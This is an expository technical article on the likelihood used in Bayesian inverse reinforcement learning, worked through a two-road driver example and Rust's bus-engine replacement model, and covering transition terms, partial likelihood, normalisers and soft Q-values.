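# The likelihood of demonstrations in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with known, unknown and parameter-dependent dynamics

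## The agent, its environment and the inference problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent values from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL infers the reward from the behaviour, and it is used when nobody can write the reward down, as is usual with people and animals. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies of the preferences of drivers and the motivations of mice in a maze. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference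 function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

The expert is the agent whose behaviour is recorded, whether or not it acts well. The observer is the person or program that studies the record. In Bayesian IRL, the observer assigns a probability to every candidate reward, rather than picking a single one, and updates these probabilities using the record. The update depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of the record if a given candidate were the true reward. To specify the likelihood, the observer needs a model of the expert's environment and a model of how the expert chooses actions in it.

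### States, actions and values

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the expert takes an action a in state s, and the environment moves to a next state s' with probability T(s'|s,a). These probabilities are the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward two steps ahead is multiplied by 0.81.

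In a simple example, a driver makes the same trip repeatedly and chooses one of two roads each time. The short road gets the driver there on time with probability φ, for a reward of 1, and late otherwise, for a reward of −θ. The long road always gives a reward of 0. The MDP has one decision state (the fork), two actions and three end states: on time, late, and arrived by the long road. Each trip ends after one action, so no reward is delayed and γ has no effect in this example, though the general formulas need it.

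Papers differ over what the reward depends on. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, write it as R(s,a), a number for each action in each state. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, write R(s,a,s'), so that the reward can also depend on the state the action led to. The choice matters when the dynamics are uncertain. With R(s,a), the short road would need a single average score, which would depend on the chance of being late. With R(s,a,s'), the penalty for lateness, θ, is separate from its probability, 1−φ. The road example therefore uses R(s,a,s').

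A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected total discounted reward of taking it now and following a stated policy afterwards. When the expert follows the best possible policy afterwards, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) · [ R(s,a,s') + γ · maxₐ' Q(s',a') ]

The bracket holds the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and the sum averages this over the possible next states, weighted by probability. Q appears on both sides, so in general a computer has to solve the equation by iteration. It starts from any guess for Q, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Rawat and Rust explain that this always converges to the unique solution when γ is below 1, but very slowly when γ is close to 1. An observer comparing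 many candidate rewards may have to solve the equation for each of them, and Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this can mean solving it thousands of times in one run.

For the driver there is nothing to iterate, because no decision follows the arrival. The equation collapses to

Q(short) = φ · 1 + (1−φ) · (−θ) = φ − (1−φ)θ

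Q(long) = 0

With φ = 0.8, a driver who minds lateness only a little (θ = 1) has Q(short) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A driver who minds it a lot (θ = 4) has Q(short) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the two roads are equally good for this driver.

### From values to choices

A driver with θ = 1 who always took the better road would never take the long one. One long trip in the record would then have probability zero under θ = 1, and the observer would have to throw that candidate out on the strength of a single odd morning. Most work in Bayesian IRL therefore lets the expert err, and lets costly errors be rarer than cheap ones. The commonest way to do so (it has several rivals) is the Boltzmann model:

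P(a|s) = exp(β · Q(s,a)) / Σₐ' exp(β · Q(s,a'))

The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the expert favours actions of higher value. At β = 0 the expert picks at random, and as β grows without limit it tends towards picking only the best action. Bajgar and colleagues treat β as known, which they describe as usual in related work.

With two actions the formula is easiest to read as odds. The odds of short against long are exp(β · [Q(short) − Q(long)]), so only the difference between the two values counts, and adding the same amount to both roads would change nothing. Setting the long road at 0 is therefore just a choice of where to start counting. With β = 2 and φ = 0.8:

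- if θ = 1, P(short) = exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + 1) = 3.320 / 4.320 = 0.769;
- if θ = 4, P(short) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + 1) = 0.5.

A larger β would widen the gap between these two figures. At β = 5, the driver with θ = 1 takes the short road with probability 0.953, while the driver with θ = 4 still takes it with probability 0.5, because a driver who values both roads equally is equally likely to choose either at any β.

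### The inverse problem

θ has been an input so far, but the observer does not know it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual assumption that the observer knows every element of the MDP except the reward and, possibly, the transition function. The observer also has a model that links reward to behaviour, such as the Boltzmann formula, and a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward before the observer sees the record.

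In the road example the observer entertains two values, θ = 1 and θ = 4, and gives each a prior probability of one half. The record D covers five trips, four by the short road and one by the long. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(θ|D) = P(D|θ) · P(θ) / P(D)

P(θ) is the prior, P(D|θ) the likelihood and P(θ|D) the posterior, which is the probability of a candidate θ given the record D. The denominator P(D) is the sum of P(D|θ) · P(θ) over all candidates, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

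That sum is trivial with two candidates. In a realistic problem, θ is a long list of numbers, perhaps one reward for every state, and the sum becomes an integral that nobody can do by hand. Samplers avoid the integral by comparing candidates in pairs, because P(D) cancels in the ratio of two posteriors. The prior also matters more in these problems. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposes a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior where most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta-shaped prior for planning tasks in which a few goal states have nearly all the reward.

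Their model also makes two assumptions about the expert, which apply to the driver too. The first is that the expert is trying to earn reward and is not experimenting to see what happens. The second is that the expert's policy is stationary, meaning it does not change with time or with what happened on earlier steps. A driver who switched to the long road for a week after one late arrival would break the second assumption. If the policy is stationary, then for a given θ, each of the five choices is a separate draw with the same probability of "short".

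Knowing θ lets the observer predict the driver's choices when the environment changes. Suppose that roadworks finish and the short road is now on time with probability 0.95. The record shows how often the driver took each road under the old φ, and those frequencies cannot predict the new choices without a value for θ. An observer who knows θ can put the new φ into the same formulas. Q(short) then rises to 0.9 for θ = 1 and to 0.75 for θ = 4, and P(short) rises to 0.858 and 0.818 respectively. The driver who was indifferent now strongly prefers the short road.

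Economists were solving this problem before it had its present name. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses in Madison, Wisconsin, to infer how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance, weighed the price of a new engine against the cost of a breakdown, including lost goodwill among passengers, which Rust could not observe directly. In a footnote, Rust described this as the "inverse" of the textbook problem, because he inferred the objective and the random process behind the states from the states and decisions. In control theory, Kalman had formulated a related inverse problem in 1964. The name inverse reinforcement learning goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.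 They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal, which they called degeneracy, so they needed a heuristic to choose among them. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir kept the whole set and put a probability distribution over it. Their method did not need a complete or faultless policy from the expert, and they showed that, for a fully specified optimal policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior.

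### Three things called "the dynamics"

Ramachandran and Amir assumed the dynamics were known, so they had only one set of transition probabilities to consider. Without that assumption there are three, and papers often use the same word for all of them.

The problem involves three sets of transition probabilities. The true probabilities determine what happens to the expert. The expert plans with the probabilities it believes in, and the observer calculates with an estimate because it does not know the true ones. Herman and colleagues separate the true dynamics from the expert's belief most clearly. They list the expert's reward, the expert's belief about the dynamics and the true dynamics as three distinct unknowns, each with its own parameters. Their algorithm starts from a naive estimate of the dynamics, which it computes from the transitions in the demonstrations.

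In the road example, φ is the true probability that the short road is on time, and it determines how often the driver actually arrives late. The driver, however, chooses according to a belief about that probability, ψ. The value that determines the choice is therefore ψ − (1−ψ)θ, and the earlier formula with φ holds only when ψ = φ. The observer's estimate of φ is written φ̂. If the observer calculates it by counting on-time arrivals over the four short-road trips, φ̂ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so it cannot equal 0.8.

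Reddy and colleagues give two everyday examples of such a gap, a driver who skids on an icy road and a player who hits a tennis ball into the net. In each case, the action may be close to optimal given what the person believes about the physics and still turn out badly. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) describes a gap on the observer's side, using two decision processes that differ only in their dynamics. The expert acts in one, and the learner, who does not know that process's transition probabilities, has to work with the other.

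Confusing the three can lead to a wrong inference about θ. Consider a driver with θ = 1 who believes that the short road is on time with probability 0.5, when the true probability is 0.8. This driver values the short road at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and takes it with probability 0.5, as would a driver with θ = 4 who knows the true probability. An observer who assumes that both drivers know the true probability will mistake the first driver's pessimism about the road for a strong aversion to being late.

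| Symbol | Name | In the road example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | reward parameter | cost of being late, 1 or 4 |
| φ | dynamics parameter | true probability that the short road is on time, 0.8 |
| ψ | believed dynamics | the probability the driver has in mind |
| φ̂ | observer's estimate of φ | the probability the observer calculates with |
| β | rationality coefficient | 2 |
| γ | discount factor | no effect, since each trip has one decision |

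Notation varies in the literature. Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor and σ for the noise scale, which is 1/β in the table's notation. Ramachandran and Amir use α for the rationality coefficient, and Reddy and colleagues use φ for the parameters of the believed dynamics.

In the base case of the example, the driver and the observer both know the road, so φ = ψ = φ̂ = 0.8. Economists call the first equality, between belief and truth, rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption, but a convenient one, because an observer with enough data on state transitions can estimate the true probabilities and then treat the expert's beliefs as known.

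## Writing the full likelihood and deciding which terms to drop

So far, the driver's record has listed only choices, with four trips by the short road and one by the long road. A demonstration also includes the outcome of each choice. Suppose three of the four short trips ended on time and one ended late. The driver chose the road but did not control the traffic, so the probability of the whole record needs a factor for the arrivals as well as one for the choices. Most work in Bayesian IRL computes only the factor for the choices. The derivation of the likelihood shows under which conditions this is exact and under which it is wrong.

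### Factorising the record

The chain rule of probability writes the probability of a sequence as a product of steps, each conditional on everything before it. For a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, let hₜ stand for everything up to and including the state sₜ. Then

P(D|θ,φ) = P(s₀|θ,φ) · ∏ₜ P(aₜ|hₜ,θ,φ) · P(sₜ₊₁|hₜ,aₜ,θ,φ)

This holds for any process, but it is of little use as it stands, because the histories grow longer at every step and the observer would need a separate probability for each. Assumptions about the expert and the environment shorten the histories.

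The probability of the action given the history simplifies to π(aₜ|sₜ;θ,φ) if the expert's choice depends only on the current state and the record includes that state in full. If the driver also considers the weather but the record omits it, the observer cannot drop the history, because wet days come in runs and yesterday's choice therefore helps predict today's.

The probability of the next state simplifies to T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ;φ) if the dynamics are Markov. Whether they are Markov also depends on what the record contains. If a road floods after three wet days, its dynamics are not Markov in a record that gives only today's weather, but they become Markov once the state includes the number of wet days so far.

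The action and the next state must not share a cause that is missing from the record. Suppose a jam blocks the short road on one morning in five, so that φ = 0.8, and a driver with θ = 1 hears about it on the radio before setting off. The driver values the short road at 1 on clear mornings and takes it with probability 0.881. On blocked mornings, the value is −1 and the probability is 0.119. Overall, the driver takes the short road 73 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of those trips are on time. To an observer who doesn't know about the radio, the arrivals look far better than φ = 0.8 predicts, because the driver has avoided most of the bad mornings. The choices also look too cautious for θ = 1, because a driver without a radio would need a θ of about 1.5 to take the short road so rarely.

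With these assumptions in place, the full likelihood of a trajectory is

P(D|θ,φ) = ρ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ;θ,φ) · ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ;φ)

where ρ gives the probability of each initial state. The three factors are the initial-state term, the policy term and the transition term. The transition term has lost its θ, which is a further assumption: the chance of a jam is the same whether or not the driver minds being late. The policy term has kept its φ, because an expert who knows the road uses φ to work out which action is better.

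Each of the driver's five trips is a short trajectory, and their likelihoods multiply if the trips are independent given θ and φ. Every trip starts at the fork, so the initial-state term is 1. With β = 2 and φ = 0.8, the policy term is 0.769⁴ · 0.231 = 0.0807 for θ = 1 and 0.5⁵ = 0.03125 for θ = 4. The transition term is 0.8³ · 0.2 · 1 = 0.1024 for both, where the last factor is 1 because the long trip can end in only one way. The full likelihood is 0.00827 for θ = 1 and 0.00320 for θ = 4. An observer who knew only the totals, not the order of the trips, would multiply both likelihoods by 20, the number of orders that fit the totals.

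### Rust's conditional independence assumption

Rust reached this factorisation in 1987 for a state that he could record only in part. He knew the mileage x of each bus engine since its last replacement and the monthly decision i to keep or replace it. Harold Zurcher knew more, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or the fact that every service bay was full. Rust put all such matters into an unrecorded variable ε and assumed that the next month's values (marked with a prime) obey

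p(x',ε'|x,ε,i) = q(ε'|x') · p(x'|x,i)

He called this the conditional independence assumption. It allows what Zurcher sees this month to be related to what he saw last month only through the recorded mileage. It also requires next month's mileage to depend on this month's mileage and decision but not on ε. The unrecorded variable then acts as fresh noise each month, which makes Zurcher's choices look random to the observer without disturbing the mileage. Rust's Theorem 2 (his equation 4.15) states what follows for the likelihood:

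P(x₁,…,x_T, i₁,…,i_T | x₀,i₀) = ∏ₜ P(iₜ|xₜ) · p(xₜ|xₜ₋₁,iₜ₋₁)

Apart from the index, which pairs each decision with the mileage just before it, this is the product of a policy term and a transition term. Shum derives it in three lines in the *Lecture notes* on Rust's paper. The chain rule gives the probability of each month's mileage and decision given all earlier months. Because the mileage process is Markov and the policy depends only on the state, only the previous month matters. Conditional independence then splits each month's probability into that of the mileage given the previous month and that of the decision given the current mileage. Shum also explains that without ε, the model could not account for Zurcher replacing the engine of one bus at 20,000 miles and keeping the engine of another at the same mileage.

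Rust admitted that the assumption was strong. A breakdown that keeps a bus in the workshop for two weeks would violate it, because the breakdown lowers the mileage and may also prompt Zurcher to replace the engine, much as the radio report affects both the driver's choice and the arrival. Rust also found evidence against the Markov assumption. If mileage were independent from month to month, one month's mileage would not help predict the next, but in his regression the previous month's mileage had a coefficient of 0.418, more than fifteen times its standard error. The effect was no longer significant at the 1 per cent level after he sorted the mileages into broad classes. He attributed this to the information lost in sorting, and went ahead with the sorted data.

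Multiplying the likelihoods of separate buses also assumes that the buses are independent. A referee objected that a shortage of service bays would make Zurcher postpone work on several buses at once, which would link their records. Rust thought the point useful but minor compared with the conditional independence assumption. Nearly forty years later, Rawat and Rust still describe conditional independence as a restriction that economists accept for the sake of computation. They point to Bayesian samplers from 2009 that relax it by simulating the unrecorded variables along with the parameters.

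### Memory and changing environments

Some experts deliberately base their choices on past events. A driver whose employer dismisses anyone who is late twice in a row has good reason to take the long road after a late arrival. If the record gives only the fork as the state, the driver's choice also depends on history, and the policy term does not factorise. Including the relevant history in the state fixes this, because "at the fork after a late trip" and "at the fork after a punctual trip" become two states with their own Q-values. The driver's policy is then stationary again, but each trip now affects the next, so the Q-values depend on γ.

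When the reward is unknown, the observer does not know which parts of the past are relevant to it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) handles this with reward machines, small finite-state devices that read a label from each visited state, update an internal state and output a reward. Each entry in the record gives the expert's state, its action and the sequence of labels up to that point. The observer runs the labels through each candidate machine to find the machine's internal state at every step. The pairs of environment state and machine state are the states of an ordinary MDP with a Markov reward, and the Boltzmann formula applies to its Q-values.

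Each candidate reward now comes with a different state space, but the transition term, a product over the recorded steps, is the same for all of them. The machine's next state is determined by its current state and the label, so each recorded step has the same probability in the combined process as in the original environment.

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grid tasks. In one, the expert had to bring coffee to an office, and reaching the office earned a reward only after a visit to the coffee machine. A learner trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.68 per run, against 0.55 for the noisy expert. In another task, where one machine made strong coffee and another made weak, the learner averaged 2.0 against the expert's 1.37. The observer was given the number of states in the reward machine and the possible reward values, which made the search much easier than it would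 be in practice.

A record may also come from several environments that share a reward. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the likelihoods then multiply, with each demonstration's policy term using Q-values from its own dynamics. Suppose a week of snow lowers φ to 0.5 and the driver, who knows this, takes the short road on two of five trips. The two candidates predict very different behaviour for that week, with P(short) equal to 0.5 if θ = 1 and 0.047 if θ = 4, which gives policy terms of 0.03125 and 0.00194. Multiplying these by the earlier 0.0807 and 0.03125, and starting from equal priors, raises the posterior for θ = 1 to 0.976. An observer who pooled all ten trips, six of them short, and used φ = 0.8 throughout instead of recomputing the Q-values for the snow would give θ = 1 a posterior of 0.377.

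Kleine Buening and colleagues go further and let the learner choose the environments. In a maze with three goal squares, an expert in a fixed layout kept going to the nearest goal, so the record contained no information about the other two. When the learner instead moved the obstacles based on earlier demonstrations, it had located all three goals after three rounds. Choosing environments adds another factor to the likelihood, the probability that the learner picked each layout. Given the earlier records, this factor does not depend on the true reward, so it is the same for every candidate reward.

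### When the transition term cancels

An observer who does not know φ holds a prior P(θ,φ) over both parameters and removes φ by integrating over it. Write A(θ,φ) for the policy term and B(φ) for the transition term, and leave the initial-state term aside for the moment. The reward posterior is

P(θ|D) = ∫ A(θ,φ) · B(φ) · P(θ,φ) dφ / P(D)

We can drop the transition term only if it multiplies the likelihood of every candidate θ by the same number. The term must therefore not depend on θ, as the notation B(φ) already assumes. This is not enough, because B and A are multiplied inside the integral, and B does not generally factor out.

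One way to separate them is to know φ. If the observer is certain that φ = φ₀, the prior puts all its weight there and the integral collapses to a single value:

P(θ|D) = A(θ,φ₀) · B(φ₀) · P(θ) / Σ_θ' A(θ',φ₀) · B(φ₀) · P(θ')

B(φ₀) is a common factor of the numerator and of every term in the denominator, so it cancels.

The other way needs no knowledge of φ but asks for two things together: the policy term must not depend on φ, and the priors on θ and φ must be independent. The integral then splits:

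∫ A(θ) · B(φ) · P(θ) · P(φ) dφ = A(θ) · P(θ) · ∫ B(φ) · P(φ) dφ

The last integral does not depend on θ, so it multiplies every candidate by the same factor and cancels against that factor in P(D), which completes the proof. If the observer does not know φ and the policy term depends on it, B stays inside the integral, where it weights each value of φ in the average of A.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because B can also be constant by accident. If a driver took the long road five times, B would equal 1 for every value of φ.

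In the base case, the driver and the observer both know that φ = 0.8. With equal priors, the full likelihood gives θ = 1 a posterior of 0.00827 / (0.00827 + 0.00320) = 0.721, and the policy term alone gives 0.0807 / (0.0807 + 0.03125) = 0.721. The late arrival has no bearing on θ here because its probability was known and was the same for either kind of driver.

Bajgar and colleagues go through the same steps for a general reward. Their equation 2 has both the policy and the transition terms. In equation 3 they hold the transition probabilities fixed, collect them in a constant c, and call the rest the partial likelihood. The constant cancels in the posterior. In an appendix on unknown dynamics, they restore the transition probabilities, and the sampler draws candidate dynamics as well as candidate Q-values. Topper and colleagues drop the transition term for the same reason, since the dynamics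 fix it and it does not vary with the reward. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula has to stay because it contains θ.

The policy term usually depends on φ, because an expert who plans usually needs the dynamics. It does not depend on φ when the expert considers only an immediate reward R(s,a). Rust points out that φ also drops out when the next state has the same distribution whatever the expert does, because the expected future value is then the same for every action and cancels from the choice probabilities. The term also does not contain φ when the expert plans with a belief ψ that the observer knows and that is separate from φ. If the driver is sure that ψ = 0.8, while the observer thinks φ may be 0.8 or 0.5, the driver's choices have the same probabilities as before, and with independent priors the posterior for θ = 1 is again 0.721.

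Dropping the transition term here requires independent priors on θ and φ. Suppose this observer also thinks that people who hate being late tend to live near good roads, and gives φ = 0.8 a probability of 0.9 if θ = 4 but only 0.5 if θ = 1. The transition term is 0.1024 at φ = 0.8 and 0.0625 at φ = 0.5, so its average is 0.09841 for θ = 4 and 0.08245 for θ = 1. The posterior for θ = 1 drops to 0.684 because three punctual trips out of four suggest a good road, which this observer associates with drivers who hate being late.

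Whether the transition term contains θ is an empirical question, and Rust's bus data illustrate how it can. The bus company moved older vehicles to charter work and low-mileage routes. Lighter use is a substitute for maintenance, and Rust conceded that a model that took mileage as given was not strictly correct. If the company chose both replacements and routes out of the same wish to avoid breakdowns, the mileages contain evidence about that wish, which is lost when the transition term is dropped.

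Keeping the transition term is never wrong when the model of the dynamics is right, but dropping it can be convenient. Kleine Buening and colleagues work on simulated robots where they can run the environment but cannot write down its transition probabilities. The observer can use the simulator to estimate Q-values by trial and error, and then compute the policy term without evaluating T(s'|s,a).

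### The initial-state term

The same argument applies to ρ(s₀). If it contains neither θ nor φ, it is a constant outside the integral and cancels. If it contains φ but not θ, it is in effect another factor of B, and the observer keeps or drops it together with the transition term.

Dropping the probability of the first recorded state loses information when that state depends on the expert's preferences. A driver who hates being late may leave home earlier, so the departure time depends on θ. The first recorded state can also depend on θ when recording starts after the expert has begun making decisions. Rust's records start in December 1974, but the company had bought some of its buses in 1972. If the first record for such a bus shows an engine with high mileage, Zurcher had already declined many times to replace it, which is evidence about his costs.

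Rust's Theorem 2 avoids the problem by conditioning on x₀ and i₀. It gives the probability of everything after the first entry without modeling how that entry arose. An observer can always do this, but loses whatever information the initial state had about θ. The loss is usually small for long records, but in a collection of very short ones, like the driver's trips, the initial states can be a large part of the data.

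### Partial likelihood and weak exogeneity

As Reid recounts in *On Partial Likelihood*, the statistician David Cox introduced the term "partial likelihood" in 1975 to formalise a method from his 1972 work, where he had called it a conditional likelihood. He considered data that arrive in pairs, X₁, S₁, X₂, S₂ and so on. The chain rule splits their likelihood into a factor for each X given everything before it and a factor for each S given everything before it, including the X of the same pair. The partial likelihood is the product of the factors for S alone. If X is the state and S the action, the partial likelihood is the policy term.

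In the policy term, each action is conditional only on what came before it. Shum's notes write the term as the probability of all the actions given all the states, but that is a different quantity, because later states can reveal earlier actions. In the bus model, mileage returns to zero after a replacement, so the full list of mileages shows every replacement except possibly the last. In the road example, an end state of "late" means that the driver took the short road. The probability of the driver's actions given all the states is therefore 1 for every θ and provides no information about θ.

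Cox's purpose was also different. In a survival study, the researcher wants to know how treatments affect the risk of death, and how the general risk changes over time is a nuisance. For each death, Cox kept the probability that this patient, out of all those still at risk, was the one who died. This probability is a ratio of exponentials much like the Boltzmann formula, and the general risk cancels from it. He accepted that the factors he discarded might hold some information about the treatments. In IRL the nuisance is φ, and it does not cancel from the policy term, even if we call that term a partial likelihood, because the Q-values depend on φ.

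Weak exogeneity, a condition from econometrics, fits the case more closely. Engle, Hendry and Richard defined it in *Exogeneity* (*Econometrica*, 1983). Under this condition, a researcher may model one variable given another and ignore how the other came about. The definition starts from a factorisation like the one above, in which the parameters λ₁ govern the conditional part and λ₂ govern the rest. The quantity of interest must be a function of λ₁ alone, and λ₁ and λ₂ must be free to vary independently, so that no value of one rules out any value of the other.

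For the driver, λ₂ is φ. If the driver has rational expectations, and so plans with the true φ, then λ₁ contains both θ and φ, and fixing λ₁ also fixes λ₂. The states are then not weakly exogenous for θ, and an observer who does not know φ has to keep the transition term. If the driver instead plans with a separate belief ψ, then λ₁ consists of θ and ψ and can vary independently of φ, so weak exogeneity holds.

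Weak exogeneity restricts which parameter values are possible. The Bayesian version also requires independent priors. In the example of the people who live near good roads, every pair of θ and φ was possible, yet the transitions still shifted the posterior.

### The dynamics remain in the Q-values

An observer who uses the partial likelihood still needs the dynamics, and assuming otherwise is the most common mistake about it. The probability of the recorded next states cancels, but the dynamics also enter the policy term through the Q-values, where they do not cancel. In Rust's model, the logit formula for Zurcher's choices contains an expected future value, which is an average over next month's mileage. The mileage parameters therefore appear in both factors of Theorem 2.

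The same five choices, four short and one long, lead to very different conclusions about the driver depending on the φ used to compute the Q-values. The figures below use only the policy term and assume that the driver and the observer both know that row's φ.

| φ | Policy term, θ = 1 | Policy term, θ = 4 | Posterior for θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03125 | 0.0000048 | 0.9998 |
| 0.8 | 0.0807 | 0.03125 | 0.721 |
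| 0.95 | 0.0769 | 0.0815 | 0.486 |

If someone takes a road four times out of five even though it makes them late half the time, they must not mind being late much. If the road almost never makes them late, the same choices are not evidence that they don't mind, and even fit θ = 4 slightly better.

The confusion is most tempting in methods that work with Q-values directly. The sampler of Bajgar and colleagues, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and computes the likelihood from them with no reference to the dynamics at all. But the prior is a prior over rewards, so the sampler has to turn its Q-values into rewards, by solving the Bellman equation backwards:

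R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) · Σₐ' π(a'|s') · Q(s',a')

This step depends on the dynamics T. A sampler with the wrong T would fit the expert's choices just as well but assign them the wrong rewards.

A comparison by Bajgar and colleagues on a grid of nine squares shows what an observer loses without the dynamics. The top right square was worth 10, and the square next to it, which the expert avoided, was worth −30. None of the 50 recorded steps entered the −30 square, so AVRIL, an earlier method that doesn't use the environment's dynamics, rated it no lower than most of the others. A version of AVRIL with access to the dynamics corrected this. The expert's detour is evidence against the square only if the observer knows that a shorter route led through it. Bajgar and colleagues add that ValueWalk would have the same fault without a model of the environment.

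### Comparing models

Dropping the transition term does not affect a comparison of rewards, or of values of β or γ, under the same known dynamics, because the term is the same for every candidate. Rust's published figures show this on real data. For his four main groups of buses and a cost that rises linearly with mileage, the log of the policy term was −300.250 and the log of the transition term, which models how far buses travel in a month, was −5755.00. The log of the full likelihood was their sum, −6055.250, about 95 per cent of which came from the transition term. Rust then fitted a short-sighted version of Zurcher, with a discount factor of 0 instead of 0.9999. The log of the policy term fell to −306.641 and the log of the full likelihood to −6061.641, a drop of 6.391 in both.

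The shortcut can give the wrong answer when the observer is comparing different dynamics. Suppose the observer wants to know whether φ is 0.8 or 0.95, and that the driver knows the true value. Averaged over the two candidates for θ, the policy term is 0.0560 for φ = 0.8 and 0.0792 for φ = 0.95, so the choices alone favour φ = 0.95 by a factor of 1.41, because the driver often used the short road. But one of the four trips on the short road was late, which would be unusual if φ were 0.95. The transition term is 0.1024 for φ = 0.8 and 0.0429 for φ = 0.95, and the full likelihood favours φ = 0.8 by a factor of 1.69. An observer who left out the arrivals would favour φ = 0.95 instead, because they would have discarded the only direct evidence about the road.

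Full likelihoods are comparable only if they are computed from the same data, encoded the same way. When Rust repeated his estimates with mileage in 175 classes instead of 90, the full log-likelihood dropped from −6055.250 to −8607.889. His model of Zurcher hardly changed, and the estimated replacement cost moved only from 9.756 to 9.769. The finer classes made each month's mileage harder to predict, which lowers the transition term however well the model accounts for the decisions.

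## Choosing the model of the expert's actions

The transition term often cancels, but the observer still has to choose a formula for the policy term. The examples so far use the Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values, which assume that the expert will act optimally from the next step on. Other formulas are also common, and they can give very different posteriors. With φ = 0.8 and β = 2, the posterior probability of θ = 1 given the same five trips ranges from 0.50 to 0.997 across the formulas below.

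### The normaliser

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula, called the normaliser, contains Q-values and therefore depends on θ. Ramachandran and Amir nevertheless wrote it as a constant. For one state and action, their likelihood is exp(α · Q*) / Zᵢ, where α is their symbol for β and Q* is the optimal Q-value. For the whole record it is exp(α · ΣQ*) / Z. In the posterior they merge Z and P(D) into a single constant Z′, which a sampler can ignore. P(D) can go, but Z has to stay, because its value differs from one reward to the next. The driver's record shows by how much:

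| | exp(β · ΣQ) | Normaliser for five trips | Policy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | exp(4.8) = 121.5 | 4.320⁵ = 1505 | 0.0807 |
| θ = 4 | exp(0) = 1 | 2⁵ = 32 | 0.03125 |

With the normaliser, the posterior for θ = 1 is 0.721. Without it, the posterior is 121.5 / 122.5 = 0.992.

The second figure is wrong, and it also depends on which outcome is scored as 0. Suppose the observer gives the 0 to being late instead of to the long road, so that the long road scores θ and being on time scores 1 + θ. This adds θ to every score and leaves the driver's choice probabilities unchanged. But the Q-values over the five trips now sum to 7.4 for θ = 1 and 20 for θ = 4, and without the normaliser the likelihood ratio is about 88 billion to one in favour of θ = 4.

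In a larger problem, leaving out the normalising term favours high rewards. If every state's reward must lie between −Rmax and Rmax, the unnormalised score is highest when every state has reward Rmax, whatever the expert did, because all the Q-values are then at their maximum.

Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler converges quickly also keeps only the term α · ΣQ*. The result still holds when the normaliser is restored, because the proof confines the rewards to a range that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states, so for a record of about N steps the log of the normaliser varies by no more than a fixed amount.

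Later papers usually write out the sum in full, including *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) still gives the 2007 likelihood as "proportional to" exp(α · Q*), which is correct for comparing two actions under one reward, but not for comparing two rewards given one action. The paper's own method is unaffected because it replaces the formula with an estimate from other tasks with known rewards, giving more weight to demonstrations and rewards similar to the ones in question.

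### Soft Q-values from random utility

The Boltzmann formula turns Q-values into probabilities, but it leaves open how the expert values the decisions still to come. The Bellman equation for optimal Q-values scores the next state by its best action, maxₐ' Q(s',a'). Soft Q-values satisfy the same equation with this maximum replaced by

V(s') = (1/β) · log Σₐ' exp(β · Q(s',a'))

The soft value is always at least as high as the maximum, and it approaches the maximum as β grows.

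Economists obtain it from random utility. Rawat and Rust treat the unrecorded variable ε from Rust's bus model as an extra reward ε(a) for each action, which the expert sees before choosing. The expert picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the extras are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale σ = 1/β, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and for two actions

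P(short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [Q(short) − Q(long)]))

This is the Boltzmann formula again. The average value of the better option, extras included, is the soft V.

The Boltzmann model and the random utility model give the same probabilities but explain them differently. In the Boltzmann model as Ramachandran and Amir use it, a driver with θ = 1 takes the long road by mistake on 23 per cent of mornings. In the random utility model, the long road is better for the driver on those mornings, perhaps because of an errand, by enough to outweigh the short road's average advantage of 0.6. Anyone who wants to help the driver needs to know which explanation is true, because a switch to the short road would help only if taking the long one was a mistake.

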